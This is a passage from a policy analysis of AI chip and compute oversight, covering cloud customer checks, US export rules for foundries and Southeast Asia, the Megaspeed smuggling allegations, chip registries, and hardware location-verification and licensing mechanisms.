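Ten providers can't each do a tenth of a training run independently and combine the results at the end, because the chips have to exchange data at every step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, that means sending about 2 terabytes per step, which would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection between cities. If the computation in each step took ten seconds, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

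SpaceX had similar problems over a much shorter distance. It struggled with delays when connecting Colossus 1 to two campuses more than 10 miles away, according to a Bloomberg report described by Constantin (2026) in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. The site also had an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* gives that mixture as a likely reason for leasing out the site. Anthropic said it would use the site mainly to serve customers.

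Training across sites is possible, despite SpaceX's difficulties. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and OpenAI said it had done the same with GPT-4.5. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network to join its AI data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia. But these companies used large sites and very fast private connections, which small providers seldom have. A regulator would still have only a few providers to question, each with a very large customer.

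A customer that wanted to use ten unrelated providers would need a training method with much less communication. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let each group of chips train its own copy of a model for about 500 steps before combining the results. In their tests, eight groups did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the example above, the chips would then exchange data for 160 seconds after every 5,000 seconds of work, which adds about 3% to the training time. However, the tested models had at most 400 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

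The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on chips from 30 independent providers across three continents. This is very close to the kind of training run that a count at each provider would miss. But it took only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, about 1,700 times less than 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet were still about a thousand times smaller than the leading runs, but were growing faster.

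The largest models of 2026 apparently still come from big sites, such as Abilene, where Oracle says GPT-6 Astra was trained. The possibility of splitting a leading training run among many small providers is a reason to prepare a shared count, but for now it gives little reason to doubt that identity checks on large orders will work.

The limits are much looser for other work. Separate clusters can answer users' requests without exchanging data at every step, and in reinforcement learning they can generate practice answers for a model that trains elsewhere. The property company JLL forecasts that running finished models will grow from 9% of data centre workloads in 2025 to 37% in 2030, while training stays at about 13%, according to wallstreet-online's *OpenAI und Anthropic ändern plötzlich ihre Strategie*. If that is right, a growing share of AI computing will be easy to spread over short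 rentals.

### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is to check customers before they need the chips. A customer would prove its identity and ownership once, and could then place large orders at short notice until the approval expired or its owners changed. A two-week check costs about $12,560 in lawyer's time, but keeping 100,000 chips idle for those two weeks would cost $168 million at $5 per chip-hour. Advance approval would be hardest on new companies that need chips immediately, so small orders should not require it.

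Reports could also arrive faster if the deadline depended on the size of the order. A provider might have to notify the government before the customer could complete a tenth of a reportable run. The deadline would be three days for an order of 100,000 H100s and about five weeks for 8,000. The notice could list only the customer's name, the site, the number of chips and the dates. If it took two hours of a lawyer's time, it would cost about $314. The government would bear the larger expense, because a three-day deadline is of little use unless officials read the notices that week. Hurried notices would also contain more mistakes, so providers would need to be able to correct them without a penalty.

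A cloud company could deal with the missing names by requiring every reseller to identify its customers and keep the same records, much as BIS's January 2026 rule required chip buyers in China to screen their remote users. This would be expensive for a start-up that sublets chips once and has no compliance staff. The start-up could instead ask the subtenant to open an account with the original provider, which would do the check for a fee.

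Resellers would have a good reason to resist giving their customer lists to their suppliers, because the suppliers could then approach those customers directly. A reseller could instead file the names with the regulator and give the supplier only a confirmation number. The supplier would then know that somebody had checked the user, but it would still need a name to investigate or suspend that user itself.

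Only a shared count of customers' compute use would reliably find the run split across ten providers, and it is the most expensive remedy. Each month, providers could send a regulator one line for each customer that used more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 700,000 H100-hours. The regulator would add up the figures for companies with the same owners. The private matching method that Egan and Heim suggest can show two providers which customers they share, but it would need an extra step to add up those customers' use.

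Resale could make the register's total too high or too low. If a small cloud company rents chips to Microsoft and Microsoft rents them to a developer, both sales could appear in the register and double the count. If Microsoft reports nothing, the developer will be missing from the register. Value-added tax has a similar problem, and tax offices deal with it by comparing one company's sales with another's purchases. Under a similar check, a reseller that bought 20 million chip-hours would have to account for all of them, perhaps 12 million sold to one customer, 5 million sold to another and 3 million unused. The regulator would attribute the hours only to the final users and ask about any that were missing.

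Building the database would probably cost less than protecting it. A register of every major developer's computing use would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services, and one leak could reveal several companies' plans. A regulator could limit the damage from a leak by collecting no technical details, deleting old entries for customers that never came near the threshold, and letting officials see a company's name only when its combined total was high enough to matter. The register would also have gaps unless other governments required their providers to take part.

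## Placing duties on chip suppliers and data centre owners

An AI chip usually stays in one building for years, even if many customers rent it in that time. The companies that made it, sold it and house it can therefore answer some of a regulator's questions however long the customer's contract lasts. There are also far fewer foundries and chip designers than cloud customers, and officials usually learn of a large data centre when it applies for permits and power. Malaysia has 117 data centre projects, at least 55 of them in operation, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*, and one office could keep track of that many.

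The regulator gives up current information about users. A supplier may know that it sent 5,000 chips to Johor, the Malaysian state with the most data centres, but not who is using them this week.

### Foundries and chip designers

A foundry depends on a chip's designer to say what the chip is for. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI products, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. TSMC reportedly stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose chip seemed to match the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei.

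The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published new rules for foundries three months later and explained why the old warning signs had failed. Foundries were supposed to be suspicious of a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but a chip with fewer transistors can also exceed the export limit. The foundry may not see the finished product, because another company often does the packaging, the stage that turns bare chips into a usable component. The foundry's contract may also forbid it to analyse the design file, which may not make the chip's performance clear anyway.

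The 2025 rule relies instead on facts that a foundry can check. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. BIS now presumes that certain logic chips made on advanced processes are controlled AI chips, so the foundry needs a licence to ship them anywhere in the world. The foundry can overcome this presumption if the designer is BIS-approved or "authorized", or if a BIS-approved packaging company verifies the chip's specifications. An authorized designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country on one of two lists of US partners, have no location or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, and agree to provide information that the foundry passes on to BIS.

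BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, only designers that had applied for full approval were to qualify, and they were to lose the status 180 days after applying. BIS postponed the April date a few days beforehand (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The Remote Access Rule of November 2026 tightened the test for designers with a location or ultimate parent in various countries of concern, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to National Law Review, a foundry generally can no longer rely on statements about these designers' finished chips, and the designer itself must be approved or authorized. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot become authorized because Israel is on neither list of partners. Those without full approval face immediate disruption, a heavy burden for companies in a friendly country with a large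 chip industry.

Blocking a chip's production is more reliable than trying to find the chip afterwards. But the foundry check only establishes who designed the chip. BIS has little reason to doubt that NVIDIA designed an NVIDIA chip, and a smuggler can buy that chip from a distributor after it has passed every foundry check.

### Licences for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, the rule has also required companies to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries. This applies even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list.

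BIS decides each application separately. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. An honest Thai cloud company could therefore wait longer for its chips because of its government's failures.

Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter files monthly reports, each due on the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If a supplier sent 100 GB300 racks to Microsoft in Johor in December, BIS would learn in early January that 389 million TPP had gone there. It would not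 learn the serial numbers, so an inspector who later found 100 racks at the site could not tell from the report whether they were the same ones.

The exemption favours American cloud companies. Microsoft can expand in Johor as soon as it gets the hardware, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. BIS presumably trusts American companies more because it can investigate and punish them at home. Section 744.24 still applies to American companies.

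Singapore shows even more clearly than Taiwan that chips can go somewhere other than where NVIDIA records the sale. It accounted for 22% of NVIDIA's revenue but used only 1% of the chips, according to 2025 figures in Head Topics. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country.

### Approved companies in the United Arab Emirates

For the United Arab Emirates (UAE), BIS approves particular companies instead of checking each shipment to them. A July 2026 rule improved the country's general export status but still requires a licence for advanced chips unless the recipient is listed. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names the eight American companies on the list as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. UAE government agencies also qualify, but state-owned companies do not.

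The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and its cloud business, Core42, have approval for 270 days, until around April 2027. They must then become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. BIS looks at an applicant's compliance record and its ability to follow the rules. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes a presumption that BIS will approve licences for recipients not on the list.

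Approving a company once takes less work than licensing every shipment, and the company has a strong reason to follow the rules because it could lose its approval. Its customers or owners may change after approval, so a fixed expiry date like G42's is a sensible precaution. BIS could use similar lists of approved companies in Singapore or Malaysia.

### A registry of chips

Monthly reports and licences produce records of sales. Several researchers have proposed going further and tracking individual chips. Fist and Grunewald (2023), in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, suggested a registry combined with random inspections, and Sastry and colleagues discussed an international version. A working registry would need at least these entries:

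| Entry | Who would file it | How an inspector would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number, model and TPP | Chip designer or server manufacturer | To identify a particular chip |
| Each sale or transfer, with the date | Seller and buyer separately | To find sales that only one side reported |
| Present owner and site | Owner | To know where to look |
| Installation or storage | Site operator | To find chips that nobody has switched on |
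| Repair, loss or destruction | Owner, with evidence | To explain a missing chip |

Suppose the registry lists 8,000 B200s at a site in Johor. The inspector would first compare that list with the operator's own inventory, then choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 400 of the 8,000 were missing, each chip chosen would have a 95% chance of still being there. The chance that all 60 chips in a sample were still there would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so a sample of that size would reveal a missing chip about 95% of the time. If only 80 were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 chips for the same confidence.

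The inspector should also pick some chips from the racks and look them up in the registry, to find unregistered hardware. Both tests depend on the inspector choosing the chips without warning. Like any site visit, they can miss remote use.

A power meter is cheaper than an inspection but much less precise. The site's 8,000 B200s, rated at 1,000 watts each, would draw up to 8 megawatts, before counting other equipment and cooling. If the whole site never drew more than 4 megawatts, the inspector should ask why, though the chips might just be idle. Losing 400 chips would lower the maximum by only 5%, which would be hard to distinguish from a month of lighter use. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* says that chips seldom draw exactly their rated power and concludes that reliable verification would need physical audits or a way to track individual processors.

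Owners could also report whole clusters, including those of companies such as Google that have no provider to report on them. BIS's 2024 proposal would have covered only clusters of at least about 101,000 H100s, so a regulator looking for smuggling would need a much lower threshold. Whoever owns the chips should have to report them, and the landlord should file a shorter report giving the tenant's name and power use. If only the landlord had to report, the regulator might learn nothing about the hardware.

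### NVIDIA's 51% condition

A supplier can impose conditions without a law. NVIDIA reportedly required that 51% of a data centre operator's business be non-Chinese. The Financial Times reported this on 3 November 2026, citing five people with knowledge of the matter, according to World Journal's *Nvidia突祭限制令 要求資料中心客戶的中國業務「不得過半」*. Sales staff gave the instruction orally, and it applied only to future contracts. NVIDIA neither confirmed nor denied the requirement to AFP, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026).

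The condition apparently dates from the summer. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* describes it in one place as a share of revenue and in another as a share of services. The two shares could differ for an operator that charged Chinese customers more than others. Because the condition isn't written down, the operator would have to ask NVIDIA's sales staff which share counted.

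Either version allows extensive Chinese use. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the limit in section 744.24. The condition reduces an operator's dependence on Chinese business, and it might keep the site below the 50% share that BIS now says an older rule already covered. It does little to limit the computing power available to any one Chinese developer.

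It could still be expensive for operators. A Singapore company told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. World Journal also reports that NVIDIA had earlier drawn up a list of approved buyers, which cut the number of eligible customers in Asia by more than half. Fewer smuggled chips then reached China, and more Chinese companies turned to renting abroad. If that account is right, stricter checks on chip sales increased the need to check remote users.

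### Megaspeed

The most prominent case involves Megaspeed, which bought roughly $2 billion of NVIDIA hardware. People often confuse the allegation that it sent chips to China with the allegation that it ran chips in Southeast Asia for Chinese companies. Sending chips to China without a licence would have been illegal, but renting them out to Chinese companies in Southeast Asia was often legal until November 2026.

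Sky News Arabia's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا* describes an October 2025 New York Times investigation, which reported that a BIS official had visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024. Three people familiar with the inspections said that officials were worried to find NVIDIA equipment still in its original boxes, because someone could ship it elsewhere after they left. The officials suspected that other chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. A registry would have helped, since an inspector could have written down the serial numbers on the boxes and come back a few months later to look for the same chips.

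NVIDIA said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence of diversion to China. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia* reports that NVIDIA also said Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. But checking shareholders can miss Chinese lenders. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites company filings showing that Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, financed Megaspeed through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which pledged its computer equipment as security.

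In November 2026 the New York Times alleged that Speedmatrix had been running NVIDIA chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by YTL. YTL Power called reports that its sites had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", and said it provided space, power, cooling and connectivity. Both accounts could be correct. Malaysia's trade ministry describes Speedmatrix as a tenant that brought its own servers and chips, so YTL might not have known what its tenant was computing, or for whom.

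US officials have confirmed that they asked NVIDIA for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025 and that NVIDIA put the company on a "no sell" list the next month, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. The New York Times claims that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. NVIDIA says the Commerce Department had given permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If both claims are true, the agency investigating the buyer knew that the shipments were continuing.

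So far, the government has not found that Megaspeed smuggled anything. It announced a criminal investigation on 16 November, and Megaspeed told NPR that it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" (*Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026). BIS then added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Star's *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. BIS can act on such a risk before it can prove a violation.

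Accounts conflict on whether Indonesian police have searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary. The Straits Times reported that they had, and that they found server racks but no AI chips. The police said they had received a request from the FBI but had not yet carried out any searches, according to The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026).

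NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November amid press reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him on 23 November. CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026) reports that President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but urged NVIDIA to continue its internal investigation of export compliance. Whatever that investigation finds, a supplier checking a $2 billion customer has a strong financial reason to accept the customer's answers. A regulator should therefore be able to inspect the supplier's file on the customer as well as the data centre.

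### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia plans to collect some of the missing information itself. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November that data centre companies would have to disclose their locations, operators, largest cloud customers, electricity use and how many AI chips they imported. According to Tom's Hardware, he acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips legally and then shipped them abroad. Malaysia has required permits for such exports of American AI chips since July 2025.

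The disclosure duty would cover only chips subject to US export controls. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027, and the ministry does not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) found the lack of details understandable, because nobody had required operators to disclose them before and most had promised their clients confidentiality.

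On 1 December Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies importing NVIDIA's chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. BIS will soon have much of that list from licence applications and exporters' monthly reports. If BIS shared the relevant entries, Malaysian customs could compare them with import declarations, and inspectors could compare both with what they found on site. Without the list, Malaysia would be checking operators mainly against their own statements.

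The planned law also includes a charge for electricity capacity that a data centre reserves but does not use, mainly to free up power for other users. The charge would also make it more expensive to import chips for a data centre that barely operates.

### How much hardware goes missing

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000, a little under two-thirds of the number of chips at Colossus 1. The range is wide because they worked from press reports and other incomplete evidence. In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of NVIDIA's chips had entered China in three months.

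Criminal cases give firmer evidence about particular shipments, but they cover only people whom investigators caught, so they cannot show how much smuggling there is in total. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. The largest alleged scheme involves employees of the server manufacturer Super Micro and about $2.5 billion of NVIDIA servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). A court may reject these charges, but if prosecutors are even roughly right about the Super Micro case, smuggling is large enough to matter and a seller's own staff can take part in it.

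The choice of countries is less well supported. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS did not publish its evidence for each one. The Megaspeed allegations concern Southeast Asia, so they do not obviously justify including Brazil. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot release, but it could at least publish the number of suspicious shipments it has found in each country.

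### Old chips, few inspectors and Chinese alternatives

New duties on sales would not cover chips that suppliers have already delivered. Owners could register those chips once, and officials could check the declarations against sales records from NVIDIA and the server manufacturers. Some owners would not respond, particularly if they no longer had the chips, but inspectors would then know which places to visit first. These older chips also matter less over time, because developers keep replacing them with much faster ones.

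A shortage of inspectors is harder to fix. BIS reportedly had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025. Quarterly visits to Malaysia's 55 operating data centres would take 220 inspections a year, and Indonesia and Thailand would add more. The new licences will also add to the workload in Washington. Inspecting a random sample would reduce the work, as would having host governments carry out checks, and both Singapore and Malaysia have offered to cooperate. Congress would probably still have to pay for more staff, because the monthly reports are useful only if BIS has enough people to read them.

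Companies in friendly countries bear much of the burden. Indonesia was already struggling to reassure data centre investors, and a consultant told The Business Times that the new controls might make NVIDIA more cautious about selling there. BIS could reduce this burden with a UAE-style list of approved local companies, short deadlines for routine licences and a published way for countries to get off the five-country list. That would also give the five governments a reason to improve their own controls, which the threat of import restrictions alone might not do.

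The remaining objection is that buyers will switch to Chinese chips. In December 2025 Huang said that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Senator John Kennedy replied that Huang was not an objective source, which is fair, but Huang could still be right. Prices are better evidence. A rack of B300s sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. Buyers would be unlikely to pay nearly five times as much if equally good Chinese chips were plentiful.

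Relaxing the controls might not win back the Chinese market. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China was telling state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, according to PC Gamer's *AI space race intensifies as China draws line in the sand*. The guidance excluded even the H20, the best chip NVIDIA could then sell in China. BIS has since allowed some licensed sales, but a rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount American users receive.

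The larger risk may be that buyers elsewhere switch to other chips. NVIDIA argues that if the world's clouds rely on foreign-made chips, foreign companies will build the models and applications too. The argument serves NVIDIA's interests, but long licensing delays could prove it right in places like Malaysia, where Johari has already told operators that they can carry on with other chips. If an operator in Johor gave up on its licence and bought from Huawei, no American supplier would be asking who its customers were.

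## Building checks into the chips

BIS has few inspectors, and an inspector has to visit a data centre to look at its chips. The chips could do some of this work themselves. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip or server that reports on or limits its location or use. Researchers have proposed four main functions, which are at very different stages:

| Function | What it proves or does | What it needs | Status in December 2026 |
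|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Shows that a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | A secret key in the chip, software and trusted servers | Working prototypes; NVIDIA offers a related tool |
| Metering | Shows how much computing a chip has done | A counter that the owner cannot reset | Ordinary monitoring exists; a tamper-resistant meter is a proposal |
| Renewable licence | Stops or slows a chip unless an authority keeps approving it | Protected firmware, a counter and someone to issue licences | Proposal for AI chips |
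| Linking limit | Lets a chip exchange data quickly only within a fixed group | Restrictions in the networking hardware | Proposal; slower chips for China are the nearest precedent |

### Checking location by signal delay

Modern AI chips can prove their identity with a secret key stored in the hardware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a location check uses this key. A "landmark server" at a known place sends the chip a message, which should contain a fresh random number so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The chip signs the message with its key and returns it. The server confirms which chip replied and measures how long the reply took.

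No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled for at most 1 millisecond each way, so the chip is within 300 km of the server:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

The chip is usually much closer than that. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A chip 30 km away might take 2 milliseconds to reply. These delays loosen the bound, but they can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A chip in Shenzhen cannot reply to a server in Singapore fast enough to seem to be in Malaysia, unless somebody has broken the chip's security and can sign replies as that chip from elsewhere.

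The closer a server is to the border, the faster the chip must answer to show which side it is on. Singapore is almost 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southernmost province, so any answer within about 13 milliseconds rules out a Chinese data centre. A Johor site can easily meet that limit. Taipei is only about 180 km from the Chinese coast, so a server there would need an answer within about 1.2 milliseconds. Adding servers narrows down the chip's location, because the chip must be inside the circle around each of them.

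The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but a chip could move between two data centres in Johor undetected.

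The method is less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, points out in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS found that a software-only system was feasible in the near future and would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The cost is low because the chips already have the necessary keys.

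A small team has since built a prototype of the check and demonstrated it on an H100 after a few weeks' work with readily available software, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. Google may already do something similar with its own chips. Two sources told Reuters that it tracks TPUs across its data centres to protect against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

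Alternatively, neighbouring machines could regularly confirm that they are still together. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes an engineer who considers this less intrusive, since nobody learns exactly where the machines are. This check would reveal the removal of a few servers but could miss a whole site that moved together.

With all these checks, it is hard to know why a chip has not responded. It may be switched off, under repair, in a data centre with no internet connection, or in China. A rule would have to state how long a chip can go without responding before its owner must explain why or admit an inspector. The regulator could use a chip registry to see which chips should be responding.

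### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install, and said its chips contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. An NVIDIA official said the software could estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. The software, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026 and is free.

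A small program on each server reads the chips' power use, temperature, utilisation and faults, and sends the readings to an NVIDIA cloud service. The program cannot change how the chips work, and NVIDIA publishes its source code so that customers can inspect it. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also checks signed evidence that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The service does not offer this check on the older H100, although the independent prototype ran on one.

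NVIDIA has moved towards making its optional tool a condition of sale. Earlier in November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require all "neoclouds" (specialist AI cloud companies) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). At the time, the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, fewer than half the number in Colossus 1.

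NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts or how it will verify location for government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The method matters because the tool's dashboard groups machines by the site at which the operator enrolled them. Auditors who relied on that label would mostly be reading the operator's declaration. A signed answer to a delay test would give them independent evidence.

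In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought the software, then optional, was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. The new requirement largely removes that objection for neoclouds that want more chips from NVIDIA, but it does not apply to a company that buys servers through a distributor and never claims to be a cloud business.

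### Metering use

A meter would record how many operations a chip has performed, or at least how long it has been busy. It would need a counter that the owner cannot reset, memory that keeps the count when the power is off, and a key to sign each reading.

Suppose 20,000 H100s each add 10²¹ operations to their counters in a month, which is roughly what 40% utilisation would produce. Together they have performed 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the European threshold, and their owner can no longer claim that they were idle. The readings do not show what the chips computed. Cloud providers already keep similar records for billing, so the counters would be most useful where a developer runs its own data centre and no outside provider has records of its usage.

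Fleet Intelligence collects much of the same data but falls short of such a meter. Its signed evidence covers the chip's identity and configuration, while the utilisation readings pass through software on a server that the operator controls.

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find out what a developer's chips have been used to train. Each chip's firmware would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the developer would keep a detailed log of each training run. An inspector could later take the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check whether they matched the logged runs. If a hidden run had used a tenth of the developer's chips and left a fingerprint on each, a sample of 30 chips would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. The hardest problem, which Shavit leaves for further research, is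 showing that a log is accurate without repeating the whole training run.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general device, which is still only a design. A separate processor would monitor the AI chip and check its activity against agreed rules, and an enclosure would protect both from tampering. The device could meter use, enforce a licence or limit the chip's connections, and its owners could update the rules as AI changed. It would require new hardware, and buyers would have to trust whoever could change the rules.

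### Licences that expire

A location check can only reveal that a chip is in the wrong country, whereas a renewable licence could stop it from working there. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) found in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that leading chips already had many of the necessary security features. They warned that these features would need strengthening against an owner with the skill and motive to defeat them.

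*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., RAND, 2024) describes a version that works without an internet connection. An authority signs a licence for one chip and a limited amount of computing. The owner loads the licence as a small file, and the chip checks the signature, then deducts the computing it does from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence.

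A licence for 2.6 × 10²¹ operations would let an H100 run at full speed for 30 days. At 40% utilisation, it would last 75 days, so a diverted chip could work for longer if its new owner used it lightly. The chip would still stop once it had used up the licence, even if nobody found it.

The licence proves only that the authority approved the chip's continued use. The authority still relies on the owner's reports, a location check or an inspection for the facts behind that approval. Intel has sold server processors with features that buyers unlock through a licence, so the basic technique exists. But no AI chip on general sale appears to need periodic government permission to run.

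Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters in May 2025 that he would propose rules to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. He now plans a bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

### Limits on linking

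Kulp and colleagues also examined a "fixed set", a group of chips that can exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with chips outside it. The networking hardware would have to recognise the group's members and enforce the limit. The limit would make it hard to combine many small purchases into one large training cluster, but each group could still run finished models.

The outside connection would have to be slower than 100 gigabits per second, which was enough in the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model trained with a method that combines results only every 500 steps. At 1 gigabit per second, each exchange would take about four and a half hours. If each step took ten seconds, the chips would spend about three-quarters of their time waiting, even with that method.

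The same limit would hardly affect a customer who serves a chatbot, because text takes up very little bandwidth. It would also only partly restrict reinforcement learning, much of which can run on separate groups. But it might seriously hamper an honest developer, who could not enlarge a cluster by buying another group and could replace a broken chip only if there were some way to add a new one to the group.

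The nearest precedent, the American export rules of 2022, is discouraging. They restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data, so NVIDIA gave the H800 links of 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s by arranging the work to need less communication. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. Nothing limited how many H800s a buyer could combine, so this is stronger evidence against a mild speed limit than against a fixed set.

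rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests phasing in such requirements, because manufacturers could introduce location checks soon, while some of the other mechanisms may need years of research to make secure. A fixed set would be useful under the Remote Access Rule, which counts linked data centres together. An operator could use it to show that two sites could not train a large model as one.

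### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make companies verify where exported AI chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to none in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

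The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Commerce would have a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that were feasible when the act became law. The committee's version would also let Commerce accept companies' existing security practices and waive some rules, according to ZDNet Korea.

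The act could therefore pass without putting a location check on any chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an operator with enough warning could move or borrow chips before the inspector came. Commerce could fix this in its regulations. It could also make signal-delay checks the normal method and keep audits for sites without an internet connection.

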